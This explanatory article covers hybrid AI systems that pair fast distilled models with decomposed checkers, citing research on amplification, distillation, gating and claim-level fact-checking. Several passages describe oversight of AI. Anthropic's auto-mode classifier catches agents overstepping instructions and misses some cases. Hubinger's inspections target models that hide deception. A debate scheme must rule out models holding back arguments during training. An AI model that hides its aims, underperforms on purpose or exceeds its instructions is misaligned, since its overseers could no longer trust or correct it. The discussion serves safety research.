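# Hybrid AI systems that pair a fast distilled model with a slower decomposed checker

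## How a fast model and a slow checker are combined

Some AI systems pair a *fast model* with a *decomposed checker*. The fast model handles most requests, answering directly in one pass or a few. The checker is separate from the fast model, and it splits an answer into small parts and judges each one separately. Checking an answer takes far more computation than producing it, so a rule usually decides which answers are checked. The checker matters most when the fast model learned its task by imitating a slow, step-by-step process, because the fast model leaves no steps for a person to read and the checker provides something readable in their place.

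A model might write a research memo about a company in a few seconds. The memo contains about fifty claims, such as a quarter's revenue, the date of an acquisition or a rival's market share. A reader can't tell from the prose which claims are wrong. A checker lists the claims, looks for evidence on each one, and marks it as supported, unsupported or contradicted.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports a claim-by-claim check of 1,440 memos from four AI agents. Of 77,272 claims, 44% were verified and 35% were partly verified. About 7% remained unverified, the evidence refuted 1.4%, and the rest were excluded as not applicable. Memos averaged about 54 claims each, so there were roughly three refuted claims for every four memos. Most refuted claims were wrong numbers, which made up 61% of those from the agent Codex and 88% of those from DeepSeek.

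Errors of this kind are easy to miss because they come with a citation. In one case from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a report stated that Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the timetable on the regulator's page it linked to gives 3 November. According to the same paper, readers cannot verify 10–20% of claims from the cited source. This is consistent with a 2025 benchmark of research tasks, cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which found citation accuracy of 78% to 94%. An unsupported claim can still be true. Another report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* gave the correct price for a takeover but cited a web page that had never existed.

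### Factored cognition, amplification and distillation

The checker applies an older idea called *factored cognition*, which means solving a task through small subtasks that people can read and carry out separately. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates it with multiplication. To find 384 × 19, one person splits it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. Someone else splits 84 × 19 into 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, and so on down to calculations that anyone can do. The person working on 4 × 19 doesn't need to know anything about the rest. If the total looks wrong, a reader can go back through the steps and find the error.

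The drawback of splitting questions is the size of the resulting tree. If every question splits in two, ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 questions at the bottom. Some tasks are also hard to split. Solving a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook takes intuitions that the reader built up over the earlier chapters, and it isn't clear how to convey those to someone who sees only one small question.

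*Amplification* improves a model's answers in the same way, by splitting the task, calling the model on each part and combining the results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) defines it for a human expert H and a model X. Given a question, H thinks of useful subquestions, has copies of X answer them, and composes a final answer from the replies. Together H and the copies form a system, written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, that can answer questions that X alone cannot.

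*Distillation* means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger process. In the 2018 scheme, X trains on the questions and answers that the combined system produces. The improved X then assists H again, which improves the combined system, and the loop repeats. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in H's place. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, though each question took about twice the computation. Since a program did all the splitting, the experiments did not show whether people can split real tasks well, as Christiano and colleagues point out.

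Distillation replaces a whole tree of model calls with a single call. It also hides the intermediate steps, because the training pairs contain only the question and the final answer. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the model may learn to solve the problem as a whole in some quite different way. They count this as a strength, since solving a problem whole is often much more efficient than solving it in pieces. However, it makes answers harder to inspect, because the tree of steps produced for each training question is not produced for a new one.

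Distillation removes steps, but it can also reduce accuracy. Evans and colleagues note that a single call cannot in general reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls, and they suggest returning to the slow process where the fast one is likely to fail. In two experiments from 2026, the amount of accuracy lost depended on the task and on the size of the student, the model that imitates the slow process.

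In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to behave as if it had already read a long chain of reasoning and to write only the solution. On grade-school arithmetic, the student reached about 92% accuracy with an eighth of the text, against 94% for the version that reasoned at length. On graph colouring, where connected points must be given different colours, the student scored 12%, down from 29% before training, while the reasoning version scored 92%. Students that absorbed only 30% to 70% of the reasoning and wrote out the rest beat the reasoning version by 4 to 5 points. The model could therefore nearly do without written steps for arithmetic, but needed at least some of them for graph colouring.

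Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, ran a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters inside a harness, a program that calls the model many times and keeps track of the results. The harness scored 43.6% on competition mathematics with 85 calls per problem. A model of the same size, trained to reproduce the harness's whole run as one continuous text, levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained the same way, closed the gap.

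Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. An outside program can search for a route between any two points in a network using a model that only detects whether two points are directly linked. The program keeps track of which points it has visited and which it still has to try. A student without the program has to process the whole network at once to decide whether a route exists. Gai and colleagues prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds ($\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$), no student of fixed depth and moderate size can do this for every network, even with a short chain of written reasoning. The proof does not rule out students that reason at greater length, and in their arithmetic experiments a student with a longer chain matched the harness.

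### From question to release

The hybrid accepts that the fast model will skip the steps, and brings decomposition back after the answer exists. The sequence runs as follows.

1. The fast model answers the question.
2. A *gate*, the rule that decides which outputs go on to the slower stage, either releases the answer or sends it to the checker. The share of all outputs that it sends on is the *escalation rate*.
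3. The checker splits the answer into parts, for example single factual claims or single lines of a calculation.
4. It judges each part against a source, a computation or the opinion of another model.
5. A rule combines the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole answer.
6. The system releases the answer, repairs the faulty parts or refuses to deliver it.

The hybrid resembles a *cascade*, a chain of models ordered from least to most compute, in which each model handles what it can and passes on the rest. A later model in an ordinary cascade usually writes a new answer, whereas the hybrid's slow checker examines the fast model's answer, and the user gets that answer with a list of verdicts.

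Splitting a text into claims makes checking expensive if a large model has to reread the source document for each one, since fifty claims then require fifty readings. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system for fact-checking peer reviews of scientific papers, avoids this by using two models. A large model writes out the factual premises of a review without seeing the paper, and a cheaper model checks each premise against the paper.

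The combining rule in step 5 can decide the outcome. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses two rules. A single sentence fails if any part lacks support. For longer responses, the paper takes the harmonic mean of the parts' scores and passes anything above 0.5. Low scores pull this kind of average down sharply.

Suppose, for illustration, that a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. Under the strict rule, a memo with 54 claims, all of them true, still fails about 42% of the time. The averaging rule can let false claims through. If nineteen claims score 0.9 and one false claim scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.64 and the response passes. A system that repairs claims one at a time can avoid choosing between these rules because it doesn't need a single verdict on the whole text.

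### Four gates

A gate can use the fast model's uncertainty to decide which of its decisions to check. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a gate for content moderation in which a second model estimates the probability that the first model's decision is right. Decisions with estimates above a threshold stand, and the others go to a human reviewer. The threshold depends on the cost of an uncaught error and the cost of a review. If an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%, assuming the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, the break-even point rises to 12.5%, so fewer decisions are worth reviewing.

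The same gate can work on single claims. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small model accepts a claim when it is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports it, and only the remaining claims go to an expensive judge. An uncertainty gate misses confident mistakes, such as the wrong date in the Amazon example, which came with no sign of doubt.

A gate can also call the slower check when an action might be dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a gate in Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code normally asks permission first, but users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier takes over the approvals. Its first stage answers with a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. The model reasons about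 an action at length only if this stage flags it.

High stakes are a third reason to check an answer, whether or not anything looks wrong with it. *Grading the Graders* (2026) compares a tool that drafts low-stakes summaries with one that writes hospital discharge summaries. A model's check of its own work may be enough for the drafts, but an unnoticed error in a discharge summary can harm a patient. The paper also notes that only some properties can be settled by a calculation or a formal rule. Where no such test exists and errors could cause serious harm, it calls for human review and a label that states the risk. Auto mode also uses stakes to decide when a check is unnecessary. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, because reads change nothing and a programmer can review and undo the edits.

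The last gate is random audit, which sends a fixed share of outputs, chosen at random, to the checker. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose audits in which staff at AI companies explain research that AI largely carried out, to test whether they understand it. They would select some of the work at random and some by risk. Random selection wastes most of its checks on outputs that are fine, but it gives every type of error a chance of being checked, including the confident and harmless-looking errors that get past the other gates.

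### Cost and delivered error

Let $c_f$ be the cost of one answer from the fast model, $c_g$ the cost of the gate, $c_d$ the cost of one decomposed check and $p$ the escalation rate. Every answer pays for the fast model and the gate, and a share $p$ also pays for the check, so the average cost per answer is

$$c_f + c_g + p\,c_d.$$

For errors, let $q$ be the share of the fast model's answers that are wrong and $s$ the share of those wrong answers that the gate selects. Let $\beta$ be the *blind-spot rate*, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts as right. A wrong answer reaches the user in one of two ways. The gate passes it over, which happens to a share $1-s$ of the wrong answers, or the gate selects it and the checker accepts it, which happens to a share $s\beta$. If the system repairs every error it catches and spoils no right answer, the *delivered error*, the share of answers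 reaching the user that are wrong after all checking, is

$$q\,[(1-s) + s\beta].$$

The symbols $q$ and $\beta$ follow *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), which studies cascades in which a verifier checks every answer. With $s = 1$, the formula reduces to $q\beta$, to which the paper adds a second term for errors in the replacement answers. Its measured blind-spot rates range from about 5% to 55%, depending on the pair of models.

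In an invented example, a fast model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The model uses 1 unit of compute per answer, a decomposed check uses 30, and the gate that selects answers for checking uses none. The gate sends 200 answers to the checker, including 70 of the wrong ones. The checker catches 56 of those 70 and accepts the other 14. The user therefore receives 44 wrong answers, 30 that the gate did not select and 14 that the checker accepted.

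| Policy | Cost per answer | Delivered error |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1 | 10% |
| Check a random 20% | 7 | 8.4% |
| Check the 20% that the gate selects | 7 | 4.4% |
| Check everything | 31 | 2% |

For the same money, the gate removes more than three times as many errors as choosing answers to check at random. The gated system spends about 107 units for each error it removes. Checking every answer halves the error rate again, but it costs another 24,000 units per 1,000 answers to remove 24 more errors, or 1,000 units per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be.

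The example also shows that the gate limits how much a better checker can help. Even a flawless checker would leave 3% of answers wrong, because the gate misses 30 wrong ones in every 1,000. With the original checker, a gate that caught 90% of the wrong answers would reduce the error rate to 2.8%.

The ratio of 30 to 1 is invented, but real ratios can be large. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of generating a misleading article with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. An article from the model Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 cents to generate and 17.89 cents to check, about 13 times as much. Web searches made up nearly two thirds of the checking cost. With a ratio of 13 instead of 30, the gated system in the example would cost 3.6 units per answer, and a system that checked every answer would cost 14.

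Both simplifying assumptions make the hybrid look better than it is. The checker in the example also receives 130 right answers. If it rejects a tenth of them, 13 go to repair, and each one that repair makes wrong adds 0.1 percentage points to delivered error. The cost formula also leaves out the money spent on repair. A system that refuses instead of repairing delivers 944 answers, 44 of them wrong, so its delivered error is 4.7%, and 56 users get no answer.

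In Anthropic's figures for auto mode, the quick filter missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the two stages together missed 17%. In the formula, $s$ is therefore 93.4% and $\beta$ is about 11%, meaning the slower stage let through roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had already caught. But adding the slower stage also reduced the share of harmless actions blocked by mistake from 8.5% to 0.4%. The estimate of $\beta$ is rough because it is based on only 52 cases. The slower stage also judges each action as a whole instead of splitting it up, so these results are evidence about following a fast gate with a slower check, but provide little evidence about decomposition.

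Another limitation of delivered error is that it counts all errors equally. If a gate selects high-stakes answers for checking, and those answers are no more likely than others to be wrong, it scores about the same as random selection in the table, even if every error it stops is dangerous.

### What random audits catch

Random selection did badly in the table because the table counts single errors. Its use is in finding faults that repeat. Suppose the fast model gets the fiscal year wrong for every company whose accounts close in June. The system audits 5% of answers at random, and the checker has a blind-spot rate of 20%. Each time the fault occurs, the chance of catching it is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Over 50 occurrences, the chance of at least one catch is

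$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{50} \approx 87\%.$$

On average, random audits stop two of the 50 wrong answers, with the first catch at around the 25th, and the other 48 reach users. The audits therefore do little for the users who receive those answers, but the operator learns that the fault exists and can then correct the model or write a gate rule for that type of company.

The number of audits needed does not grow with traffic. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same calculation to detect AI providers that secretly depart from the computation they promised. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of the cheating, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detection, whether the service handles a million requests or a billion. Common faults take far fewer audits to find. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of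 finding at least one failure.

The 87% figure assumes that the checker's misses are independent, which may well be false. A real checker may be unable to recognise the fiscal-year error, in which case it will miss that error every time. In the extreme case, where the checker always catches 80% of fault types and never catches the other 20%, the chance of discovering a given fault within 50 occurrences drops to 74%, and further auditing with the same checker cannot raise it above 80%.

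The same weakness distorts estimates of the system's accuracy that rely on the checker. In the worked example, 44 of every 1,000 delivered answers are wrong. If the operator ran the same checker over all of them, it would again accept the 14 errors it had accepted before and find about 24 of the 30 that the gate had not sent to it. The measured error would be about 2.4%, a little over half the true figure. Rajput and colleagues point out that in any cascade, a measure computed with the system's own verifier leaves out the errors the verifier cannot detect. They conclude that operators need a small, regular sample of answers whose truth has been established independently. In practice, a person or a different method has to do some of the auditing.

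### Checking an answer and seeing how it arose

*Legibility* is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check the reasoning offered for an answer. It includes being able to check the answer and being able to see how the model produced it, and a system can provide one without the other. A decomposed checker provides the first. Its list of claims and sources lets a reader confirm the revenue figure in the memo, but it doesn't show why the fast model chose that figure or recommended buying the shares.

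Research on models that reason in internal numerical states instead of text makes a similar distinction. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) separates monitorability from faithfulness. Monitorability is whether an observer can detect some property from a model's outputs, and a model can have it without being faithful, which requires that its stated reasoning reflect what drove the decision.

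Auto mode's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic deliberately removes the agent's reasoning and everything else it wrote, so that this text cannot lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action. The classifier can catch a harmful action even when the agent conceals its reasons. It cannot detect an agent whose actions look harmless but whose written reasoning would reveal harmful intent, so Anthropic treats monitoring of the reasoning as a separate, complementary safeguard.

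## Early proposals that keep the slow process available after distillation

The 2018 training loop, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), leaves two ways to solve a problem. A user can make one quick but less reliable call to the distilled model, or have the same model split the problem into parts, which takes many calls. In 2019 Evans and colleagues proposed keeping both methods and choosing between them for each problem.

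In the proposal called "IDA, Fast and Slow", the fast process makes one call to a neural network and the slow process makes at most *n* calls to the same network. The system always runs the fast process first, then decides whether to run the slow one. The slow process solves the problem again from the start instead of checking the fast answer, so the design is closer to a two-stage cascade. It restores some legibility because each problem sent to the slow process comes with a tree of smaller problems that a reader can follow.

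This was a proposal, not an experiment. Evans and colleagues wrote that they were not working on it as of June 2019 and hoped others would take it up.

### Deciding when to run the slow process

Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to decide when to call the slow process. The first is to train the decision rule end to end, based on how well the whole system performs. The system runs both processes on every training problem and learns where the extra calls helped. The second is to call the slow process when the fast model's confidence is low. This relies on the fast model being *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

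A gate based only on confidence can disagree with a trained decision about when to run the slow process. Suppose a slow run uses 50 calls and a right answer is worth 200 calls. The slow run is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 25 percentage points. It does so on a problem where the fast process succeeds 40% of the time and the slow one 90%, but not on a harder problem where the rates are 10% and 15%. The fast model is least confident on problems like the second, so the confidence gate would escalate them, whereas a trained decision could learn not to. Evans and colleagues make the same point when they write that the system has to recognise the harder problems "that will benefit from more compute time".

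A drawback of the trained decision is that it needs a standard of correctness to learn from, and IDA is meant for problems whose answers people cannot supply in large numbers. On the hardest ones, the slow process's answer would probably have to be treated as correct.

Evans and colleagues also ask for three comparisons before anyone credits the gate with an improvement. First, the system should beat a method that uses the same fixed amount of compute on every problem. If the gate escalates a fifth of problems at 50 calls each, the average is 11 calls, so the fixed method should get 11 calls per problem. Second, the system should beat a simple rule of thumb, such as using more compute for multiplications with more digits. Third, it should beat an adaptive method that does not split problems, such as a recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps and can learn when to stop.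 There was reason for caution, since in experiments by Fojo and colleagues that Evans and colleagues cite, recurrent networks with a fixed number of steps did about as well as those that learned when to stop.

*NaturalThoughts* (2025) later built a choice between fast and slow answers into a single model by training it on a random mix of answers with and without written reasoning. The model could then run in always-reasoning, never-reasoning, or adaptive mode. Increasing the share of training examples with reasoning from 20% to 60% raised accuracy in the always-reasoning mode from 34.7% to 37.5% on a set of difficult science questions, but also made responses longer.

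### The tree behind 384 × 19

The multiplication example from the previous section shows why a fast model might need the slow process. To multiply using IDA, a network that can already add also learns products of single digits and multiples of ten, and how to split a large product into smaller ones. It can then work out 384 × 19 through the following tree.

- 384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19
  - 300 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9 = 5,700
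  - 84 × 19 = 80 × 19 + 4 × 19 = 1,520 + 76 = 1,596
- Total: 7,296

IDA avoids working through the full tree for every large problem. Once the network can answer 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in one call each, it needs only those two calls and an addition to solve 384 × 19. It then trains on the result until it can give 7,296 in one call, and moves on to larger numbers. If everything went well, it would eventually answer 79,332 × 2,927 in one call, though nobody had written out the full tree for a problem of that size.

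Evans and colleagues expect this to fail with an ordinary network. A small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even when trained on correct answers, and IDA makes the task harder because the network learns from its own answers, including the wrong ones. They did not implement the example.

A larger network would help with multiplication, but network size and question length fix how much computation a single call can do, while the tree can keep growing. The multiplication tree grows relatively slowly because it needs one single-digit product for each pair of digits, one from each number, so 384 × 19 needs six products and 79,332 × 2,927 needs 20. Other trees grow exponentially. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means searching about 810,000 sequences, and a single call can only approximate that search.

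Later, in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to reproduce the results of several multi-step prompting methods without the steps. The distilled models did better than the original model answering directly, and needed less computation than the multi-step methods. However, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, distillation failed for chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Yu and colleagues suggest that future systems should save slow reasoning for the tasks they cannot yet do well, much as Evans and colleagues had proposed.

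Letting the student write out its steps doesn't always solve the problem. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models a search procedure for puzzles such as cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for hidden digits. Solving one means guessing, following the consequences and backing out of dead ends. The training failed on every type of model tested. The students learned to write verdicts in the right format, but the verdicts did not depend on the evidence. Such a transcript would look like a careful check when none had taken place, which is a good reason to keep the slow process itself instead of a model that imitates its transcripts.

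### AlphaZero keeps its search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, was the main precedent for IDA. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that looks at a position and returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. A search uses the network to explore possible continuations, concentrating on promising moves, and arrives at better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays itself using the search, and training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

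$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the result of the game. The term with $z$ and $v$ penalises bad forecasts, the term with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ penalises departures from the search's choice of moves, and the last term keeps the parameters small. In the language of IDA, the search amplifies the network and the training distils the search. The better network makes the next search stronger.

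AlphaZero keeps using search after training. In its matches it had a minute for each move and examined 80,000 chess positions a second, or nearly 5 million per move. Two papers show how much search adds by testing programs with and without it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) tests AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tests two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which builds on AlphaZero. The table gives Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. Ratings for Go and chess are on separate scales.

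| Program | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 |

A rating gap of 200 points gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, so with a gap of 2,130 the raw Go network would almost never beat the full program. The network was still a strong player, rated within 90 points of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search to defeat the European champion. In chess, AlphaZero's network solved 56.1% of a set of puzzles on its own and 95.6% with a search of 400 simulations.

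Larger distilled models trained on more data lose less of their teacher's strength. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters, about ten times the size of AlphaZero's, on 15 billion evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. It reached grandmaster level against people online without any search, although it runs once for each legal move. Its tournament rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach".

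The comparison with AlphaZero supports keeping a slow process but is weaker evidence for the rest of the proposal. AlphaZero has no gate. It searches on every move and, as Evans and colleagues point out, uses a fixed proportion of its remaining time regardless of the position's difficulty. Its search also follows the exact rules of the game. IDA replaces those rules with a learned imitation of human reasoning steps, so it can split a problem incorrectly. It can also get the parts wrong. If a problem has 20 parts and the network gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, the whole answer is right only 82% of the time.

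### Inspecting the model for hidden aims

Evans and colleagues proposed using the slow process to improve answers. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described using it to inspect the fast model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this intermittent oversight. In the IDA loop, a model M learns to imitate a human who can consult M, and training periodically switches to a stronger version of this pair as its target. Intermittent oversight adds an inspection at each switch, in which the human and the model together examine M for deception or other potentially catastrophic behaviour.

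Besides reading M's answers, the inspectors use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Checking answers alone could miss a hidden aim, because a model with one might answer every ordinary question correctly. The amount of inspection work depends on how often the training target changes and, unlike a checker's work, does not grow with the number of questions the finished model answers.

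Hubinger's paper includes the fast-or-slow choice in a footnote about saving human effort. The model can take the human's place in the slow process for some questions, and does so more often when it is confident.

### Correcting the model over time

Paul Christiano, who introduced IDA, asked when it is enough to correct a model after it makes mistakes. His *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the model's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The definition excludes any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

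Under this condition, nobody has to anticipate every difficult case. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it, and the losses in the meantime are small. Reviewers also don't need to approve each decision before it takes effect. The training signal has to be right on average for the decisions the model actually makes, and reviewing a random sample of them could provide that.

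Christiano states the aim as a bound on total loss. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from one of them, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The system should do nearly as well as an aligned model, one that acts as its overseers intend, with a total shortfall of at most

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T}).$$

The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks. If $\rho$ and the unstated constant are both 1 and $k$ is 100, the bound on the average loss is 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. For the first 10,000 decisions in this example, the bound is no lower than the maximum loss per decision, so it guarantees nothing. Retraining ten times as often would make the bound ten times tighter. But if a single decision can destroy most of what is at stake,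 $\rho$ is so large that the bound is useless.

The mathematics guarantees such a bound only for convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. For neural networks, Christiano argues informally that if training has trouble finding good solutions, this should hold back aligned and misaligned models alike.

Two faults in the company memos from the previous section show how the three proposals differ. If a model confidently makes the fiscal-year error every time, it would not trigger the slow process in "IDA, Fast and Slow". Hubinger's inspectors would probably pass it too, since an honest mistake is not deception. Regular retraining would gradually correct the error, but some readers would already have received wrong figures. If a model deliberately favours one company in its valuations, its confidence level would again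 not expose the fault, but Hubinger's inspection is meant to find it. Retraining would remove the bias only if the reviewers could recognise it in the memos.

### When the fast model is confident or knows more

All three proposals depend on noticing that something is wrong, but a fast model can be wrong with high confidence or have information that its overseer lacks. Evans and colleagues, Hubinger and Christiano each recognized a version of this problem.

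Evans and colleagues propose using calibrated confidence to decide when to fall back on the slow process. They expect the distilled model to make larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, where a calibrated model would report low confidence. They cite work by Guo and colleagues showing that modern networks are poorly calibrated by default and that temperature scaling, a simple correction that rescales the network's scores by a single learned number, fixes this well. Temperature scaling makes confidence more accurate on average, but it largely preserves the order of answers from most to least confident, so an error near the top stays near the top. Even with perfect calibration, about ten of every 1,000 answers given with 99% confidence are wrong, and the system would release them without using the slow process.

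Hubinger worries that the model, M, could hide what it is doing. The overseer is always at least as strong as the systems M learned to imitate, but M could become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Hubinger thinks the method needs such compression to compete with other ways of training AI. Even a stronger overseer might not be enough, because deception may be easier to hide than to find.

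One of Hubinger's replies is to inspect the model often enough to catch deception as it begins, before the model starts to conceal it. Another is to confirm that the model is *myopic*, which would be easier than finding the deception itself. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches the answer that a large tree of people consulting one another would give. It ignores the consequences of its output, so it has no reason to deceive anyone for a later advantage. Both replies depend on good enough transparency tools, and Hubinger acknowledges that training might not produce models transparent enough to pass inspection.

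In Christiano's view, the low-stakes assumption removes every part of the problem except the model's extra knowledge. He writes that even where large changes are slow and difficult, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Retraining would not help, because the reviewers would keep approving the harmful decisions. He thinks a good training objective probably requires "knowing what the model knows". He considers low-stakes settings a good place to look for such an objective, but does not supply a method for finding it.

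*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, later described how such a method might work for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time before the operators reset the machines. Every answer and action goes through a debate, in which one model breaks its argument for an answer into smaller claims and another estimates the probability that each claim is true. The operators regularly retrain the agent on the results. A finished research paper has to pass several debates in a row before anyone uses it. Repeating the debate helps catch flaws that a single debate misses by chance, but not flaws that every debate misses.

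The model's extra knowledge is still a difficulty. A debater can present an argument with a flaw that neither side has the computing power to find, and Buhl and colleagues rely on a new form of debate that they believe avoids this. They also need evidence that the models are not deliberately holding back good arguments during training, which they did not yet know how to obtain. The scheme works only when the stakes are low. If a few errors could cause great harm, retraining would come too late, and the developers would need assurance beforehand that an agent that behaved well in training would also do so in use.

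## Checking an answer claim by claim

Four years after Stuhlmüller, Evans and colleagues proposed "IDA, Fast and Slow", Stuhlmüller helped build a decomposed checker for real documents. He and George, both at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, described it in *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023). It finds hallucinations in summaries of scientific papers. Unlike the slow process in the earlier proposal, it keeps the finished summary and checks the claims in it. Dhuliawala and colleagues published nearly the same method at about the same time under the name Chain-of-Verification.

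In this work, a *hallucination* is a claim that the supplied source does not support, even if another source would. For example, if a paper describes how a city introduced a transport policy, a summary that says the policy was meant to make the city more sustainable contains a hallucination unless the paper states that goal. The method therefore tests only whether a summary is faithful to its sources, so a summary that accurately repeats a paper's mistakes will pass.

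### One summary, step by step

Elicit's test task gives a model a question and eight abstracts and asks for a summary that cites a paper for each claim. One summary, about hospital waiting times, cited Giuntella (2015) as finding that immigration reduced waits for outpatient referrals, suggesting that policies affecting the population can indirectly affect waiting times and healthcare costs. It also cited Propper (2002) as finding that family doctors with a budget to pay for some services secured shorter waits for their patients.

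In the full method, a model first extracts the claims from the text. For research summaries, George and Stuhlmüller saved computation by treating each sentence as one claim and checking only sentences with a citation.

Next, the system checks each claim in a separate model call containing only that claim and the abstracts it cites. The model writes a critique, answers yes or no on whether the abstracts support the claim, and offers a corrected claim if the answer is no. Partial support counts as no. GPT-4 found that Giuntella's abstract supported the finding about immigration but not the wider conclusion about policy and costs. Propper's abstract described an investigation into whether these doctors secured shorter waits but gave no result. A reader could easily miss this error, since the sentence is plausible and cites a real paper on the right subject.

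To judge a summary as a whole, the method estimates the probability that each claim is correct and multiplies the estimates:

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}.$$

If the product falls below a threshold, the summary counts as hallucinated. With invented probabilities of 0.4 for the Giuntella sentence and 0.1 for the Propper sentence, the product is 0.04. The formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent, and it tends to give longer summaries lower scores. Twenty claims at 0.95 each give 0.36, while two doubtful claims at 0.7 each give 0.49, so with a threshold of 0.4 the longer summary would fail and the shorter one would pass.

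Finally, the system combines the critiques of the failed claims and asks the model to rewrite the summary but leave everything else unchanged. A rewrite that followed the two critiques would drop the remark about policy and costs, and would say that Propper studied the question but leave out the findings.

### Accuracy and self-correction

George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on the summarization task of HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries. One of the two contains a subtle hallucination, so random guessing would be right half the time. On 4,000 items, the method reached 76.2% accuracy with GPT-4, the best result on this task at the time. GPT-4 scored 75.5% when it reasoned step by step about the summary as a whole, so checking claim by claim added 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The weaker ChatGPT gained 10 points, from 61.2% to 71.2%. It scored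 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single reply, which suggests that most of its gain came from judging each claim in a separate call.

They then applied the method to summaries for 200 questions that people had asked Elicit. The table gives their estimates of how many hallucinations each summary contained before and after the model revised it, and the share of summaries in which the checker reported at least one.

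| Model | Hallucinations per summary | Summaries with a reported hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 → 0.46 | 63% → 40% |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 → 0.49 | 54% → 42% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 → 0.95 | 83% → 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 → 1.24 | 87% → 82% |

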